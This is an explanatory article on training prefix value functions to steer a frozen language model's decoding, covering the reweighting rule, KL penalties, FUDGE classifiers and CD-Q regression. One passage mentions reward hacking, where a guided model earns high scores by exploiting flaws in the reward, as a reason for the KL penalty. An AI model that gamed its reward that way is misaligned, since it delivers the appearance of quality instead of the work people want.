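# Training prefix value functions for reward-guided language model decoding

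## What a prefix value is and how it changes the next token

A prefix value function takes an unfinished piece of text and predicts how good the finished text will be. Developers can use it to steer a language model as it writes, without changing the model's weights. Names for this technique include controlled decoding, value-guided decoding and reward-guided text generation. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, where developers retrain the model until its responses score well.

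A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The decoding program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The *base model* is the frozen model whose probabilities the scorer adjusts. A *prefix* is the prompt plus the response so far, and the shortest prefix is the prompt alone. A *rollout* is a completion that a model samples from a prefix all the way to the end.

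A *reward* is a number assigned to a complete response. It can come from a reward model (a network trained on people's comparisons of responses), a checker that compares the answer to a maths problem with the known one, or a simple rule. In one experiment in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) used response length as the reward because it is easy to measure and free of noise.

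### Why a reward for whole responses does not pick the next token

Suppose the base model has written half of a solution and two tokens are plausible next. The checker can't score the solution until it is finished, so choosing between the tokens depends on the rewards each could lead to, and those depend on everything the model might write afterwards. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a tree in which prefixes are the branching points and complete responses are the leaves. Only the leaves carry rewards. Scoring one leaf takes little compute, but next-token probabilities that favour good leaves require a sum over the whole tree of continuations, as *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. With just two plausible tokens per step, a continuation of 100 tokens can end in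 about 10^30 different leaves.

Using the reward model to score unfinished text is a shortcut that can produce arbitrary scores. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proved this. Reward-model training compares complete responses, so the training loss doesn't constrain the scores of partial ones.

In practice, trained reward models mostly do not behave sensibly on partial text. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained ordinary reward models from seven starting networks and tested how often each one picked the response people had preferred out of two. The models were right 84% to 94% of the time on complete responses, but only 48% to 60% of the time on the first halves of the same responses, where guessing gives 50%. The first halves contain enough information to do better, since a version of the largest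 model with extra training on intermediate positions reached 88.9% on them.

The damage can show up in the generated text too. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary reward model's scores for partial text to steer a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The average score from a separate reward model rose from −6.47 to −3.51 on harmful requests but fell from 1.81 to −9.57 on general instructions.

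### The expected value of a prefix

The number to ask for instead is the *expected value* of the prefix: the average reward of the responses the base model would write from it. With s for the prefix and r for the reward,

V(s) = average of r(complete response), over the base model's rollouts from s.

For a complete response, V equals the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes a reward model, which scores the whole answer, from a value function, which estimates how much reward remains from the current point in the response.

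If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, V(s) is the probability that a rollout from s succeeds. This probability can change greatly within a response, even though all the response's tokens share one final reward. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated it at successive points in model-written solutions by sampling many continuations. In one trigonometry solution, the estimate fell by 0.992 across the false claim "The only solution is x=0", which followed a correct step. In another solution, a correct counting step raised the estimate by 0.430.

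V(s) is not a grade for the text in s. A clumsy opening that the base model usually repairs has a high value, and an elegant one that it cannot finish has a low value. Change the base model and the values change with it. That dependence is appropriate for guidance, since the base model is going to write the rest. Hariri and colleagues note that when a system commits to one prefix and returns one completion from it, the expected value is the best possible score for that prefix. (If the system will gather many completions and pick among them later, this no longer holds exactly, because the worth of another completion depends on those already in hand.)

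One can estimate V(s) without training anything by sampling rollouts from s and averaging their rewards, but this takes a lot of computation. Scoring 20 candidate tokens at each of 300 positions, with 10 rollouts per token, takes 60,000 completions for a single response. Even then, the estimate of a success probability near 0.4 is typically off by about 0.15. A *prefix scorer* is a network trained to output an approximate value directly.

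### From values to token probabilities

These ideas come from reinforcement learning, which distinguishes the value of a situation from the value of an action taken in it. The distinction matters in a board game, where the position that follows a move depends on the opponent's reply. In text generation, appending token z to prefix s always produces the same longer prefix, sz, so the value of choosing z is V(sz), as Hu and colleagues explain. One prefix scorer is therefore enough to compare candidate tokens, because it can score the longer prefix that each one produces. In practice, Hu and colleagues score only the candidates that the base model ranks highest, since a vocabulary is large.

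The *reweighting rule* then combines the two sources of information:

new probability of z = p(z|s) × exp(λ V(sz)) / Z.

Here p(z|s) is the base model's probability, and Z is the sum of the numerators over all candidates, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The *guidance weight* λ (lambda) sets how strongly the values affect the new probabilities. At λ = 0, the base model's probabilities are unchanged. Many papers instead use a *temperature* η (eta), equal to 1/λ.

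If two candidate tokens, A and B, have base probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and values 0.2 and 0.6, then with λ = 2 the weight of A is 0.7 × exp(0.4) ≈ 1.044 and that of B is 0.3 × exp(1.2) ≈ 0.996. Dividing each weight by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Value of the lengthened prefix | 0.2 | 0.6 |
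| Reweighted, λ = 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reweighted, λ = 10 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Base probability times value | 0.44 | 0.56 |

B is three times as valuable as A, yet at λ = 2 the rule still gives A a slightly higher probability. This is because the rule penalizes moving away from the base model, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For new probabilities π and base probabilities p, the KL divergence is the sum over tokens of π(z) × log(π(z)/p(z)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π puts weight on tokens that are unlikely under the base model. In the example, it is about 0.08 at λ = 2. Always choosing B would raise it to log(1/0.3), or about 1.2.

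The argument for the penalty is that both the reward and the scorer are imperfect. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Q♯* that the penalty limits reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward, and the loss of abilities the model already had. Mudgal and colleagues kept their comparisons to divergences below 10 over a whole response, because beyond that point guided models showed clear signs of overfitting to the reward. Hu and colleagues report that guiding every token can do worse than guiding only some.

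Mudgal and colleagues proved that the reweighting rule strikes the best balance for a single token. Their objective is λ times the gain in expected value, minus the KL divergence:

λ × (average of V(sz) under π − V(s)) − KL(π‖p).

Combining both terms under one sum turns the objective into log Z − λV(s) − KL(π‖q), where q is the reweighted distribution. Only the KL divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals q, so q maximizes the objective. In the example, the objective is about 0.07 for the reweighted probabilities, 0 for the base model, and about −0.64 for always choosing B.

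V(s) assumes that the scorer guides only the next token and that the unguided base model writes everything after it. This is a limitation because the scorer also intervenes at every later step.

The last row of the table shows a different rule, which fits rewards of 1 and 0. If V is a probability of success, then by Bayes' rule the chance of token z *among successful responses* is p(z|s) × V(sz) / V(s). That gives 0.14/0.32 and 0.18/0.32, or about 0.44 and 0.56. When these probabilities are multiplied along a whole response, every intermediate value cancels, leaving the base model's probability of the response times its reward, divided by the value of the prompt. So with exact values, the procedure samples only the base model's successful responses, in their original proportions. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) treat this as one case of a general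 recipe and stress that exact values are usually unavailable, so learned values must be used instead. Expected values in an exponent do not cancel in this way, which is one reason to train on soft values instead.

### Shared constants and the martingale property

Adding the same constant to every candidate's score changes nothing under the exponential rule. The constant multiplies every weight by the same factor, and the division by Z removes it. Subtract 0.32 from both values in the example and the probabilities are still 0.51 and 0.49. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024) in fact writes the rule with the value of the current prefix subtracted, which looks different and does the same thing. (Direct multiplication is another matter. It ignores a shared factor, but adding 1 to both values would move its result from 0.44 and 0.56 to 0.64 and 0.36.)

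Guidance therefore depends only on differences between candidates' scores at the same step. A scorer could accurately predict which prompts are hard, and so have a low average error, without helping to choose a token. Rashid and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a reward model gives zero to every unfinished response and the correct reward to every finished one. This model fits the preference data perfectly, but guiding with it has no effect on any token except the last.

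The other fact concerns how values move along a response. In the example the current prefix has value 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32, because the base model will choose A or B with just those probabilities. In general, the average value of the next prefix, under the base model, equals the value of the present one:

V(s) = sum over z of p(z|s) × V(sz).

A sequence with this property is a *martingale*. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) uses the standard example of a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their present holdings. Single steps can still be large, as the drop of 0.992 shows, but the gains and losses balance on average. This holds only when tokens are sampled from the base model. Under the reweighted probabilities, the next value averages about 0.40 instead of 0.32, which is the kind of increase guidance is meant to produce.

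Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, use the property for a related problem, estimating averages over a model's outputs. They add up the expected one-step changes in a prefix score along each sampled text and use the total as a correction. If the scores are exact prefix values, each expected change is zero and the estimate has no variance.

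This property provides a consistency check for a prefix scorer. If the scorer's predictions drift upwards on average along the base model's own rollouts, some of them are wrong. But a scorer can pass the check at almost every step and still be inaccurate. For example, one that outputs 0.5 for every unfinished text passes at every step except the last, where its prediction is compared with the actual reward.

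### Three choices in training a scorer

Prefix value functions differ in what they are trained to predict. The simplest target is expected value, which for rewards of 1 and 0 is the output of a classifier on partial texts. Zhou and colleagues predict the distribution of rewards and use it to compute soft values, which give rare high rewards more weight than the expected value does. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) tries to predict the reward of the best continuation. If one rollout in a hundred earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the best-continuation score is 1 and the expected value is 0.01. The best-continuation score seems a poor guide when a frozen base model has to find that continuation by sampling.

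A *Monte Carlo target* labels every prefix of a completed response with that response's reward. This label is correct on average if the base model wrote the continuation, but it is noisy, because a good prefix may end badly by chance. A *bootstrapped target* uses the scorer's own estimates for later prefixes as labels, relying on the martingale property. Mudgal and colleagues trained scorers both ways.

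The remaining choice is which texts to train on. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, sample only from the frozen base model, which keeps data collection simple. But guidance leads the model to prefixes it would rarely write on its own, and *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) argues that a scorer trained only on base-model texts scores these prefixes inaccurately. It proposes generating new training texts with the guided model and training the scorer again. Zhou and colleagues combine the two approaches by having the guided model write the opening and the base model finish the response.

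## Classifiers trained on partial texts: FUDGE

When the reward is 1 for texts with some attribute and 0 for all others, the expected value of a prefix is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, which a classifier can learn to predict. In *FUDGE* (Future Discriminators for Generation), Yang and Klein (2021) trained such classifiers to steer language models towards a topic, a rhyme or a formal style.

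### From Bayes' rule to a prefix classifier

FUDGE uses the multiplication rule for rewards of 1 and 0. With *a* for the event that the finished text has the attribute, Bayes' rule gives each token z the probability

P(z | s, a) = p(z|s) × P(a | sz) / P(a | s).

The base model gives p(z|s), and the classifier gives P(a | sz), the probability that the finished text will have the attribute if it begins with sz. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so programs can ignore it. In practice, they add the logarithms of the other two factors.

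Many systems also raise the classifier's probability to a power to strengthen control. Yang and Klein avoided this in their poetry and translation experiments because any power other than 1 departs from Bayes' rule. *ECO Decoding* (Shin, Kim and Ko, 2025) instead adjusts the powers at every token, according to how uncertain the base model and the classifier are. In its chatbot experiments, this raised the share of FUDGE's replies with the requested emotion from 77.0% to 81.0%.

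The classifier reads a fragment but makes a prediction about the whole text. In one of Yang and Klein's poems, the line had to end on its tenth syllable with a rhyme for "fear". After seven syllables, the program could have written "clear", which rhymes but would have come too early. It wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable. A classifier that scored only the fragment would have had no basis for favoring "pretty", which doesn't rhyme with "fear".

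For the same reason, an ordinary text classifier is not a ready-made substitute, as Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) point out in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*. The classifier has to learn both what the attribute looks like and what the base model tends to write next. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) consider such a classifier hard to train reliably in *TRACE Back from the Future*.

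### Training on every prefix

The training recipe is short:

1. Collect complete texts and label each one 1 if it has the attribute and 0 if it does not.
2. Cut each text into all its prefixes.
3. Give every prefix the label of the complete text.
4. Train a network to output a probability q for each prefix, with the cross-entropy loss: −log q if the label is 1, and −log(1 − q) if it is 0.

A prefix can therefore have the label 1 without showing the attribute, and identical prefixes can have different labels. Suppose "Thank you for" opens ten training texts, seven of them formal. If the classifier outputs q for this prefix, the total loss on it is −7 log q − 3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. In general, the best output for a prefix is the proportion of training texts starting with it that have the attribute. These labels are Monte Carlo targets. Most long prefixes occur only once in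 the data, with a label of 0 or 1, so the network has to infer the proportion from similar prefixes.

That optimum is a probability under the distribution of the training texts, so it equals the base model's own probability of success only if the base model generated those texts.

### Couplets and topics

In two of their three experiments, poetry and topic control, Yang and Klein trained the classifiers on text generated by the base model. They sampled 10 million generations from GPT2-Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and used them for both experiments.

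In the poetry task, the program is given the first line of the couplet that closes a Shakespeare sonnet. It must write a second line in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, with every second one stressed) that rhymes with the first and ends a sentence. A rule-based checker decides whether it has succeeded. Yang and Klein took random passages of roughly 10 to 30 syllables from the generations and cut up to ten syllables off the end of each. They trained three small recurrent networks on the shortened passages, one each for metre, rhyme and sentence ending. The rhyme and sentence networks also receive the number of syllables left, and the rhyme network receives the required sound. During generation, the program adds the three networks' log-probabilities to the base model's.

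To control topic, FUDGE uses a single network that predicts whether a given word will appear in the rest of the text. Given a list of N topic words, Yang and Klein sum the N log-probabilities and multiply by 4/N, which amounts on average to asking for four words picked at random from the list. They measure success by counting the distinct related words, none of them on the list, in an 80-token text.

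| | Couplets: success rate | Couplets: perplexity | Topics: related words per text | Topics: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 37.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.21 | 55.8 | 0.28 | 24.9 |
| PPLM | 0 | 60.8 | 0.48 | 43.1 |
| Boosting topic words | – | – | 0.14 | 33.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 70.9 | 0.59 | 40.7 |

PPLM is an earlier method that uses gradients to change the base model's internal activations. *Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is under another language model, and lower values usually indicate more fluent text.

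On the 154 test lines, FUDGE succeeded about 68 times and the fine-tuned model about 32 times. Shakespeare's second lines passed only about 69 times, largely because the checker rejects loose rhymes and any word missing from its pronouncing dictionary. The 10 million generations contained essentially no correct couplets, so FUDGE had to combine three parts it had learned separately to produce the full attribute.

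FUDGE also made the text less fluent. Perplexity rose by 60%, and an automatic grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44, the same as the fine-tuned model's. The base model never produced a correct couplet in the test, so correct couplets must have low probability under it, and some loss of fluency is unavoidable.

Fluency fell much less in the topic experiment, which also directly tests the benefit of looking ahead. The "boosting" method only raises the probability of the listed words at the next token. It often degenerated into repeating the list, and it produced fewer related words than the unguided model. When people compared the two methods, they marked 75% of FUDGE's texts as on topic, against 49% for boosting, and rated their fluency 4.21 out of 5, against 2.50. The evidence that FUDGE beats PPLM on the automatic measure is weaker (p = 0.04), but human raters also marked more of FUDGE's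 texts as on topic, 74% against 45%.

### When someone else writes the training texts

Yang and Klein's third experiment aimed to make translations of informal Spanish conversations more formal. They trained the classifier on formal and informal English sentences written by people about entertainment and music. The gains were small. The average formality score rose from 0.45 to 0.51, and BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 16.98 to 17.96. With a translation model already fine-tuned on such conversations, formality rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and BLEU barely changed. Many of the changes were only to punctuation or capital letters. The obvious alternative, rewriting the finished translations with a style-transfer model, was worse. It raised formality to 0.96 but cut BLEU to 7.87 because much of the meaning was lost.

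Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, object that FUDGE here multiplies two probabilities that come from different distributions. The damage is easy to see in an invented case. Suppose the translation model is equally likely to open with "So" or "Then", and finishes formally 60% of the time after either. Exact guidance would leave both at 0.5. But if only 10% of the human-written texts that open with "So" are formal, against 60% of those that open with "Then", the classifier cuts the probability of "So" to 0.14. The output moves away from the base model and the chance of a formal translation stays at 60%. Texts from a stronger model would cause the reverse error, since the classifier would favour ambitious openings that the base model can't finish. (Yang and Klein list it as an advantage that developers can swap in any base model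 with the same tokens, but the classifier's probabilities would still describe the old texts.)

Developers can also create a mismatch by balancing the labels. Yang and Klein did not balance theirs but thought that doing so would probably help. Balancing may help a network learn a rare attribute, but the output then no longer estimates the true success probability. For example, if two tokens have true success probabilities of 0.02 and 0.20, and training counts each success 20 times, the optimal outputs become 0.29 and 0.83. The second token's advantage shrinks from a factor of 10 to 2.9. Dividing the predicted odds by 20 before guidance would restore the factor of 10.

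To remove the mismatch, Meng and colleagues had the base model write the training texts. They sampled eight translations for each of 10,000 Spanish sentences, labelled each complete translation with the same formality classifier that FUDGE used, and gave that label to every prefix. BLEU reached 20.84 and formality 0.54. This supports their objection but does not isolate it, because they also used a different network and added a second term to the loss. (Mudgal and colleagues later retrained FUDGE itself on base-model rollouts.)

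Meng and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the added term, which penalizes violations of the martingale property. If every predicted success probability is within a factor δ of the true one, the KL divergence between exact and learned guidance is below (2L + 2) log δ for a response of L tokens. If the predictions also satisfy the martingale property exactly, the bound falls to 2 log δ, regardless of length. For 100 tokens and errors of up to 10%, this lowers the bound from about 19 to about 0.2.

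A FUDGE classifier can give useful guidance even when it is trained on texts that the model did not write. Jin and colleagues used FUDGE to make Qwen2.5-72B speak Japanese simple enough for beginners, with a classifier that learned five difficulty levels from a web corpus. In conversations with the model, six students understood 83.3% of its replies, compared with 39.4% with a simple prompt and 58.3% with a detailed one. The sample is tiny, and the classifier's score had far more weight than Bayes' rule would give it, at 0.8 against 0.2 for the base model. Who wrote the training texts probably matters less for an attribute like vocabulary level, which shows in nearly every word, than for the correctness of a proof.

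### Scoring only the top 200 tokens

FUDGE has to run its classifier once for every candidate token, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000. Yang and Klein therefore score only the 200 tokens that the base model ranks highest and discard the rest. A discarded token can't be selected, even if no other token would lead to the desired attribute. Yang and Klein give this as one reason why FUDGE can't guarantee success.

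The loss from scoring fewer candidates seems modest. In the topic experiment, success was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400. With 200 candidates, an 80-token text still needs 16,000 classifier scores, but the networks are small, and each test set took at most 15 minutes on one graphics processor. With a larger classifier, Jin and colleagues cut the list to 50, and they suspect that this also kept the text fluent under strong control. Instead of shortening the list, Director, which Shin and colleagues describe, adds a second output layer to the language model and scores the whole vocabulary at once.

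### Adding classifiers together

FUDGE combines attributes by assuming that they are *conditionally independent* given the prefix, meaning that knowing whether the finished text has one attribute doesn't change the probability that it has the other. Then P(a and b | s) = P(a | s) × P(b | s) for a prefix s, so the program can add the two log-probabilities. Yang and Klein thought metre, rhyme and sentence ending were roughly independent in this sense, but admitted that the assumption may be imperfect for topic words.

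In a hypothetical case where it fails, the base model gives tokens A and B equal probability, and the line must both rhyme and end a sentence.

| Share of continuations that | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyme | 50% | 40% |
| End a sentence | 50% | 40% |
| Do both | 0% | 40% |
| Product of the first two rows | 25% | 16% |

After A, the words that rhyme never end the sentence. Even if both classifiers are perfectly accurate, their product still favours A, with a new probability of 0.61, although every success comes after B. More data for either classifier won't fix this, because the error comes from multiplying their outputs.

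Dependence of this kind is common in real data. *CoInD* (2025), a paper on diffusion models (which mostly generate images), notes that attributes that should be independent are often correlated in training sets, for example because of how the samples were selected. In dialogue, Shin and colleagues found that FUDGE produced the requested emotion in 77.0% of replies when it controlled emotion alone, but in only 66.2% when they added a classifier for the type of utterance, such as a question or a directive. Dependence could explain the drop, but so could a weak second classifier that steers the text away from the requested emotion. FUDGE produced the requested utterance type in only 41.1% of replies even when it controlled utterance type alone.

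The direct fix is to train one classifier on the joint label, which is 1 only when the text has both attributes. This would not have worked for the couplets, because almost no training text had all three attributes. Training a separate network for each attribute gave each one enough positive examples to learn from, and that advantage may well outweigh a moderate error in the product.

Weng and colleagues approximate the base model with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text for which a program can average over all continuations exactly. Their classifier scores a complete text by multiplying one weight per token. The product of two such classifiers has the same form, so the same calculation can average the *joint* score over continuations, whereas FUDGE multiplies two separate averages. In the example, averaging the joint score would correctly give A a score of 0. The drawbacks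 are that the hidden Markov model approximates the base model only crudely and the classifier ignores word order.

### Classifiers that read a command

Each classifier described so far covers a fixed attribute or family of attributes. *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (Zhang, Glass and He, 2022) replaced them with one classifier that reads a written command, such as a request for a sports story, followed by the prefix. The label indicates whether the finished text matches the command. For each training text, grammar rules generate a true command, labeled 1, and a false one that changes the topic, the length or both, labeled 0. The network is GPT-2 small with one yes-or-no output.

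The new label also changes the probabilities. If there are four topics and the false command names one of the other three at random, a topic with true probability P gets an optimal output of 3P/(1 + 2P). A topic with a probability of 0.25 then scores 0.5, and one with 0.5 scores 0.75. The topics stay in the right order, but the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.5, so guidance is weaker than Bayes' rule prescribes.

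Zhang and colleagues tested it on news stories with a set topic and length, and on restaurant and business reviews with a set sentiment and length. The command version satisfied both attributes in 91.4% of news stories and 64.0% of reviews, compared with 88.0% and 56.4% for ordinary FUDGE with two separate classifiers. But a version with no commands and a yes-or-no output for each option did better, at 91.8% and 80.5%, so most of the gain seems to come from the yes-or-no labels. The commands add flexibility in wording. With commands not used in training, classifiers trained on the grammar's output satisfied both attributes in 82.6% of news stories, compared with 60.3% for classifiers trained on 20 fixed templates.

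A single classifier for all attributes does not assume that they are independent, but it needs training examples that combine them. When Zhang and colleagues removed all training commands that paired a certain topic or sentiment with a length, success on those pairs fell from 91.4% to 54.8% for news and from 64.0% to 4.6% for reviews. A language model fine-tuned to follow the same commands lost at most two percentage points. On topics that were absent from training, the classifier's accuracy was 3.8%, compared with 22.2% for the fine-tuned model.

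### Outcome labels for an implicit reward model

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps FUDGE's labels but changes the network. It starts from the *implicit reward model*, which consists of a trained language model and a frozen reference copy. It has no separate score output; a text's score depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it than the reference does. An earlier version applied the correct-or-incorrect label only to the total for the whole response, and users then treated partial totals as scores for prefixes. Many ways of dividing the total among the tokens fit that loss equally well, so training does not determine the prefix scores. Rashid and colleagues found the same problem in ordinary reward models.

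The new *implicit prefix-value reward model* applies the outcome label to every prefix. After t tokens, the score is

v(t) = (β/t) × sum over the first t tokens of log(π(token) / π_ref(token)),

where π is the trained model's probability, π_ref the reference model's, and β a constant. Dividing by t stops the score from growing with length. The loss is FUDGE's cross-entropy with a margin: it pushes v(t) above a threshold m for every prefix of a correct solution and below −m for every prefix of an incorrect one. Training also uses one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, so half of the labels are 1 however hard the problem is. Because of the margin, Gao and colleagues do not treat the result as a calibrated probability.

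The relabelling helped to locate mistakes. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, the score for a model built on Qwen3-0.6B rose from 25.4 to 39.1 (out of 100). With the larger Qwen3-8B, it rose only from 42.2 to 45.6. Giving early prefixes more weight raised the small model's score to 40.1 but made the model worse at picking the best of several complete solutions. Giving late prefixes more weight had the opposite effects.

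This design would suit guided decoding, since one pass through each of the two models gives a log-ratio for every token in the vocabulary, without a shortlist of 200. But Gao and colleagues used it to check solutions and train models, and one of their measurements is discouraging for guidance. They stopped solutions at random points, took the five most probable next tokens, and completed the solution once from each, for 2,500 completions in all. The accumulated score ranked a successful branch above a failed one 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. The change in score from the added token had a correlation of just 0.02 with success. Even an accurate scorer would show a low correlation here, because one token rarely decides a long solution and a single completion is a noisy measure. But guidance uses only the differences between candidate tokens, and this result is very little evidence that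 the model gets them right.

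## Regression on rollouts and one-step targets: controlled decoding

FUDGE's cross-entropy loss needs labels of 0 or 1, but many rewards, such as a reward model's score or a response's length, can take other values. In *controlled decoding*, Mudgal and colleagues instead train the prefix scorer by regression, minimizing the squared difference between its output for each prefix and a target. They compare two targets. CD-FUDGE, their adaptation of FUDGE, uses the reward for the full response. CD-Q, their own method, uses the scorer's current estimates for the prefixes one token longer.

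Both targets stand in for a number that is too expensive to compute. With v(s) for the scorer's output and V(s) for the true expected value, the ideal loss for a response would be

L* = ½ × sum over its prefixes s of (v(s) − V(s))²,

averaged over prompts and over the base model's responses.

### CD-FUDGE: one rollout's reward as the label

CD-FUDGE replaces V(s) with r, the reward of the response that contains s:

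L_F = ½ × sum over prefixes s of (v(s) − r)².

The base model generates the responses, and every prefix of a response gets that response's label, as in FUDGE. A 300-token response therefore supplies 300 training examples but only one independent draw of the reward.

Most of these labels differ from the expected value. If 30% of the rollouts from a prefix earn 1 and the rest earn 0, V(s) is 0.3, a number that never appears as a label. Squared error recovers it anyway. Over many rollouts from s,

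average of (v(s) − r)² = (v(s) − V(s))² + variance of r.

The cross-term is zero because r − V(s) averages zero. The scorer's output affects only the first term, so the best output is V(s). In the example, the average squared error is 0.30 for an output of 0, 0.25 for 0.5, and 0.21 for 0.3, which is the lowest possible. Nikulkov proves the same result for reward models trained with this loss at every position.

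L_F therefore exceeds L* by an amount that doesn't depend on the scorer's weights, so on average the two losses have the same gradient. Mudgal and colleagues prove this as a lemma. The result holds only if the base model wrote the rest of the response, since otherwise r does not average to V(s). The variance of the rewards keeps the training loss above zero even for a perfect scorer, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to accuracy.

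(The sum in L_F matters too. If a developer divided each response's loss by its number of tokens, short responses would count for more. With length as the reward, a prefix that leads equally often to responses of 100 and 200 tokens would then get a value of 133 instead of 150.)

From the lemma, Mudgal and colleagues derive a convergence theorem. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, brings the scorer to weights that minimize L* if four conditions hold:

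- The loss changes at a bounded rate as the weights change.
- Some setting of the weights minimizes the loss.
- The squared length of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current loss and the minimum (the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality).
- The average squared length of the gradients stays below a fixed bound.

The third condition is demanding because it implies that the gradient vanishes only at a global minimum. The losses of large neural networks do not satisfy it in general. The theorem also guarantees only the best scorer that the network can represent, which may be far from V. Results can be poor in practice. Wang and colleagues found that value networks trained on final rewards correctly identified whether a solution's chances rose or fell between two points only about 51% of the time.

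### CD-Q: the scorer's own estimates as the label

CD-FUDGE needs fresh rollouts from the base model, and CD-Q removes that requirement. It starts from the martingale property. With the final reward added, this becomes the *Bellman identity*, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = r(s) if s is a complete response,

V(s) = sum over z of p(z|s) × V(sz) otherwise.

These equations determine V completely, since one could start from the rewards of all complete responses and work backwards to the prompt. CD-Q trains the scorer to satisfy them. Its target t(s) is the right-hand side with the scorer's estimates v in place of the true values V, and its loss is

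L_Q = ½ × sum over prefixes s of (v(s) − t(s))².

Mudgal and colleagues modelled this on the deep Q-network, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games. One update goes as follows:

1. Take a response with a known reward and run the base model over it to get the next-token probabilities p(z|s) at every prefix.
2. Run the scorer to get v(sz) for every possible next token z, including tokens that the response does not contain.
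3. Compute t(s) for each unfinished prefix as the average of these values, weighted by p(z|s). For the complete response, use the reward.
4. Hold t(s) fixed and adjust the scorer's weights so that v(s) moves towards it.

In the earlier example, with base probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and values of 0.2 and 0.6, the target is 0.32. If the scorer currently outputs 0.50 for the prefix, the update lowers that score a little.

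Holding the target fixed is known as *stopping the gradient*. It makes earlier estimates move towards later ones and not the other way round, which is the right direction because the reward comes at the end. Nikulkov analyses the effect of not doing this for a simpler target, which uses only the value of the token actually in the response. Suppose tokens A and B are equally likely, and A always leads to a reward of 1 and B to a reward of 0. If the gradient also flows through the targets, the loss is lowest when A has a value of 0.75 and B has a value of 0.25, which halves the difference that guidance depends on. CD-Q's full average avoids this distortion, because the true values bring its loss to zero, but letting the gradient through caused problems for an earlier method with the same target.

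CD-Q can learn from responses that the base model did not write. A CD-FUDGE label, like a FUDGE label, depends on who wrote the rest of the response. In CD-Q, the response only determines which prefixes the scorer trains on, because the target is computed from the base model's next-token probabilities. Developers can therefore reuse human-written texts or another model's outputs, after scoring each one once.

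CD-Q needs the base model's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every prefix. For a 300-token response and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 15 million numbers, so in practice the base model has to run alongside the scorer during training. A base model available only through a service that returns text would not work.

The version of CD-Q that Mudgal and colleagues used also lacks a convergence theorem, though they point to a modified version that has one. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one-step learning converges under suitable conditions when every situation has its own entry in a table, and Monte Carlo learning avoids divergence.

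A network shares weights across prefixes, so an update to v(s) also changes the estimates that make up its target. Suppose a scorer has a single positive weight w, and outputs w for an unfinished response and 2w for the complete one that always follows. The reward is 0, so both outputs should be 0. An update on the unfinished response moves w towards its target, 2w, which raises the target too. If training repeats only this update, both outputs grow without limit. Updates on the complete response lower w more strongly than this update raises it, so it helps to train on all the prefixes of a response, as CD-Q does. But CD-Q's targets also include values for tokens that appear in no training response, and no label corrects those values directly.

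### Earlier value networks for text

Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, had already used the same sum over all next tokens. They trained a value network, the *critic*, and used its estimates to train a translation model. To reduce the risk of divergence, they computed the targets with a copy of the critic that changed more slowly. When they dropped the copy and let the gradient flow through the target, the squared error fell, but the values became a very unreliable training signal. They also had to add a penalty that pulls the values of all next tokens towards their mean, because the critic could otherwise assign far too high a value to tokens that the translation model rarely picked.

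Overrating rare tokens is a particular danger in guided decoding because it barely affects CD-Q's loss. If the scorer overrates a token with base probability 0.001 by 3, the target is off by only 0.003. But with a guidance weight of 2, the same error multiplies the token's unnormalized probability by exp(6), or about 403. If all the tokens are equally good, its probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.29.

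Guiding a frozen model with a value network also appeared first in translation and image captioning. *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues, 2021) describes two 2017 systems that predicted the final score of each unfinished text and combined that prediction with the model's log-probabilities to choose which texts to extend.

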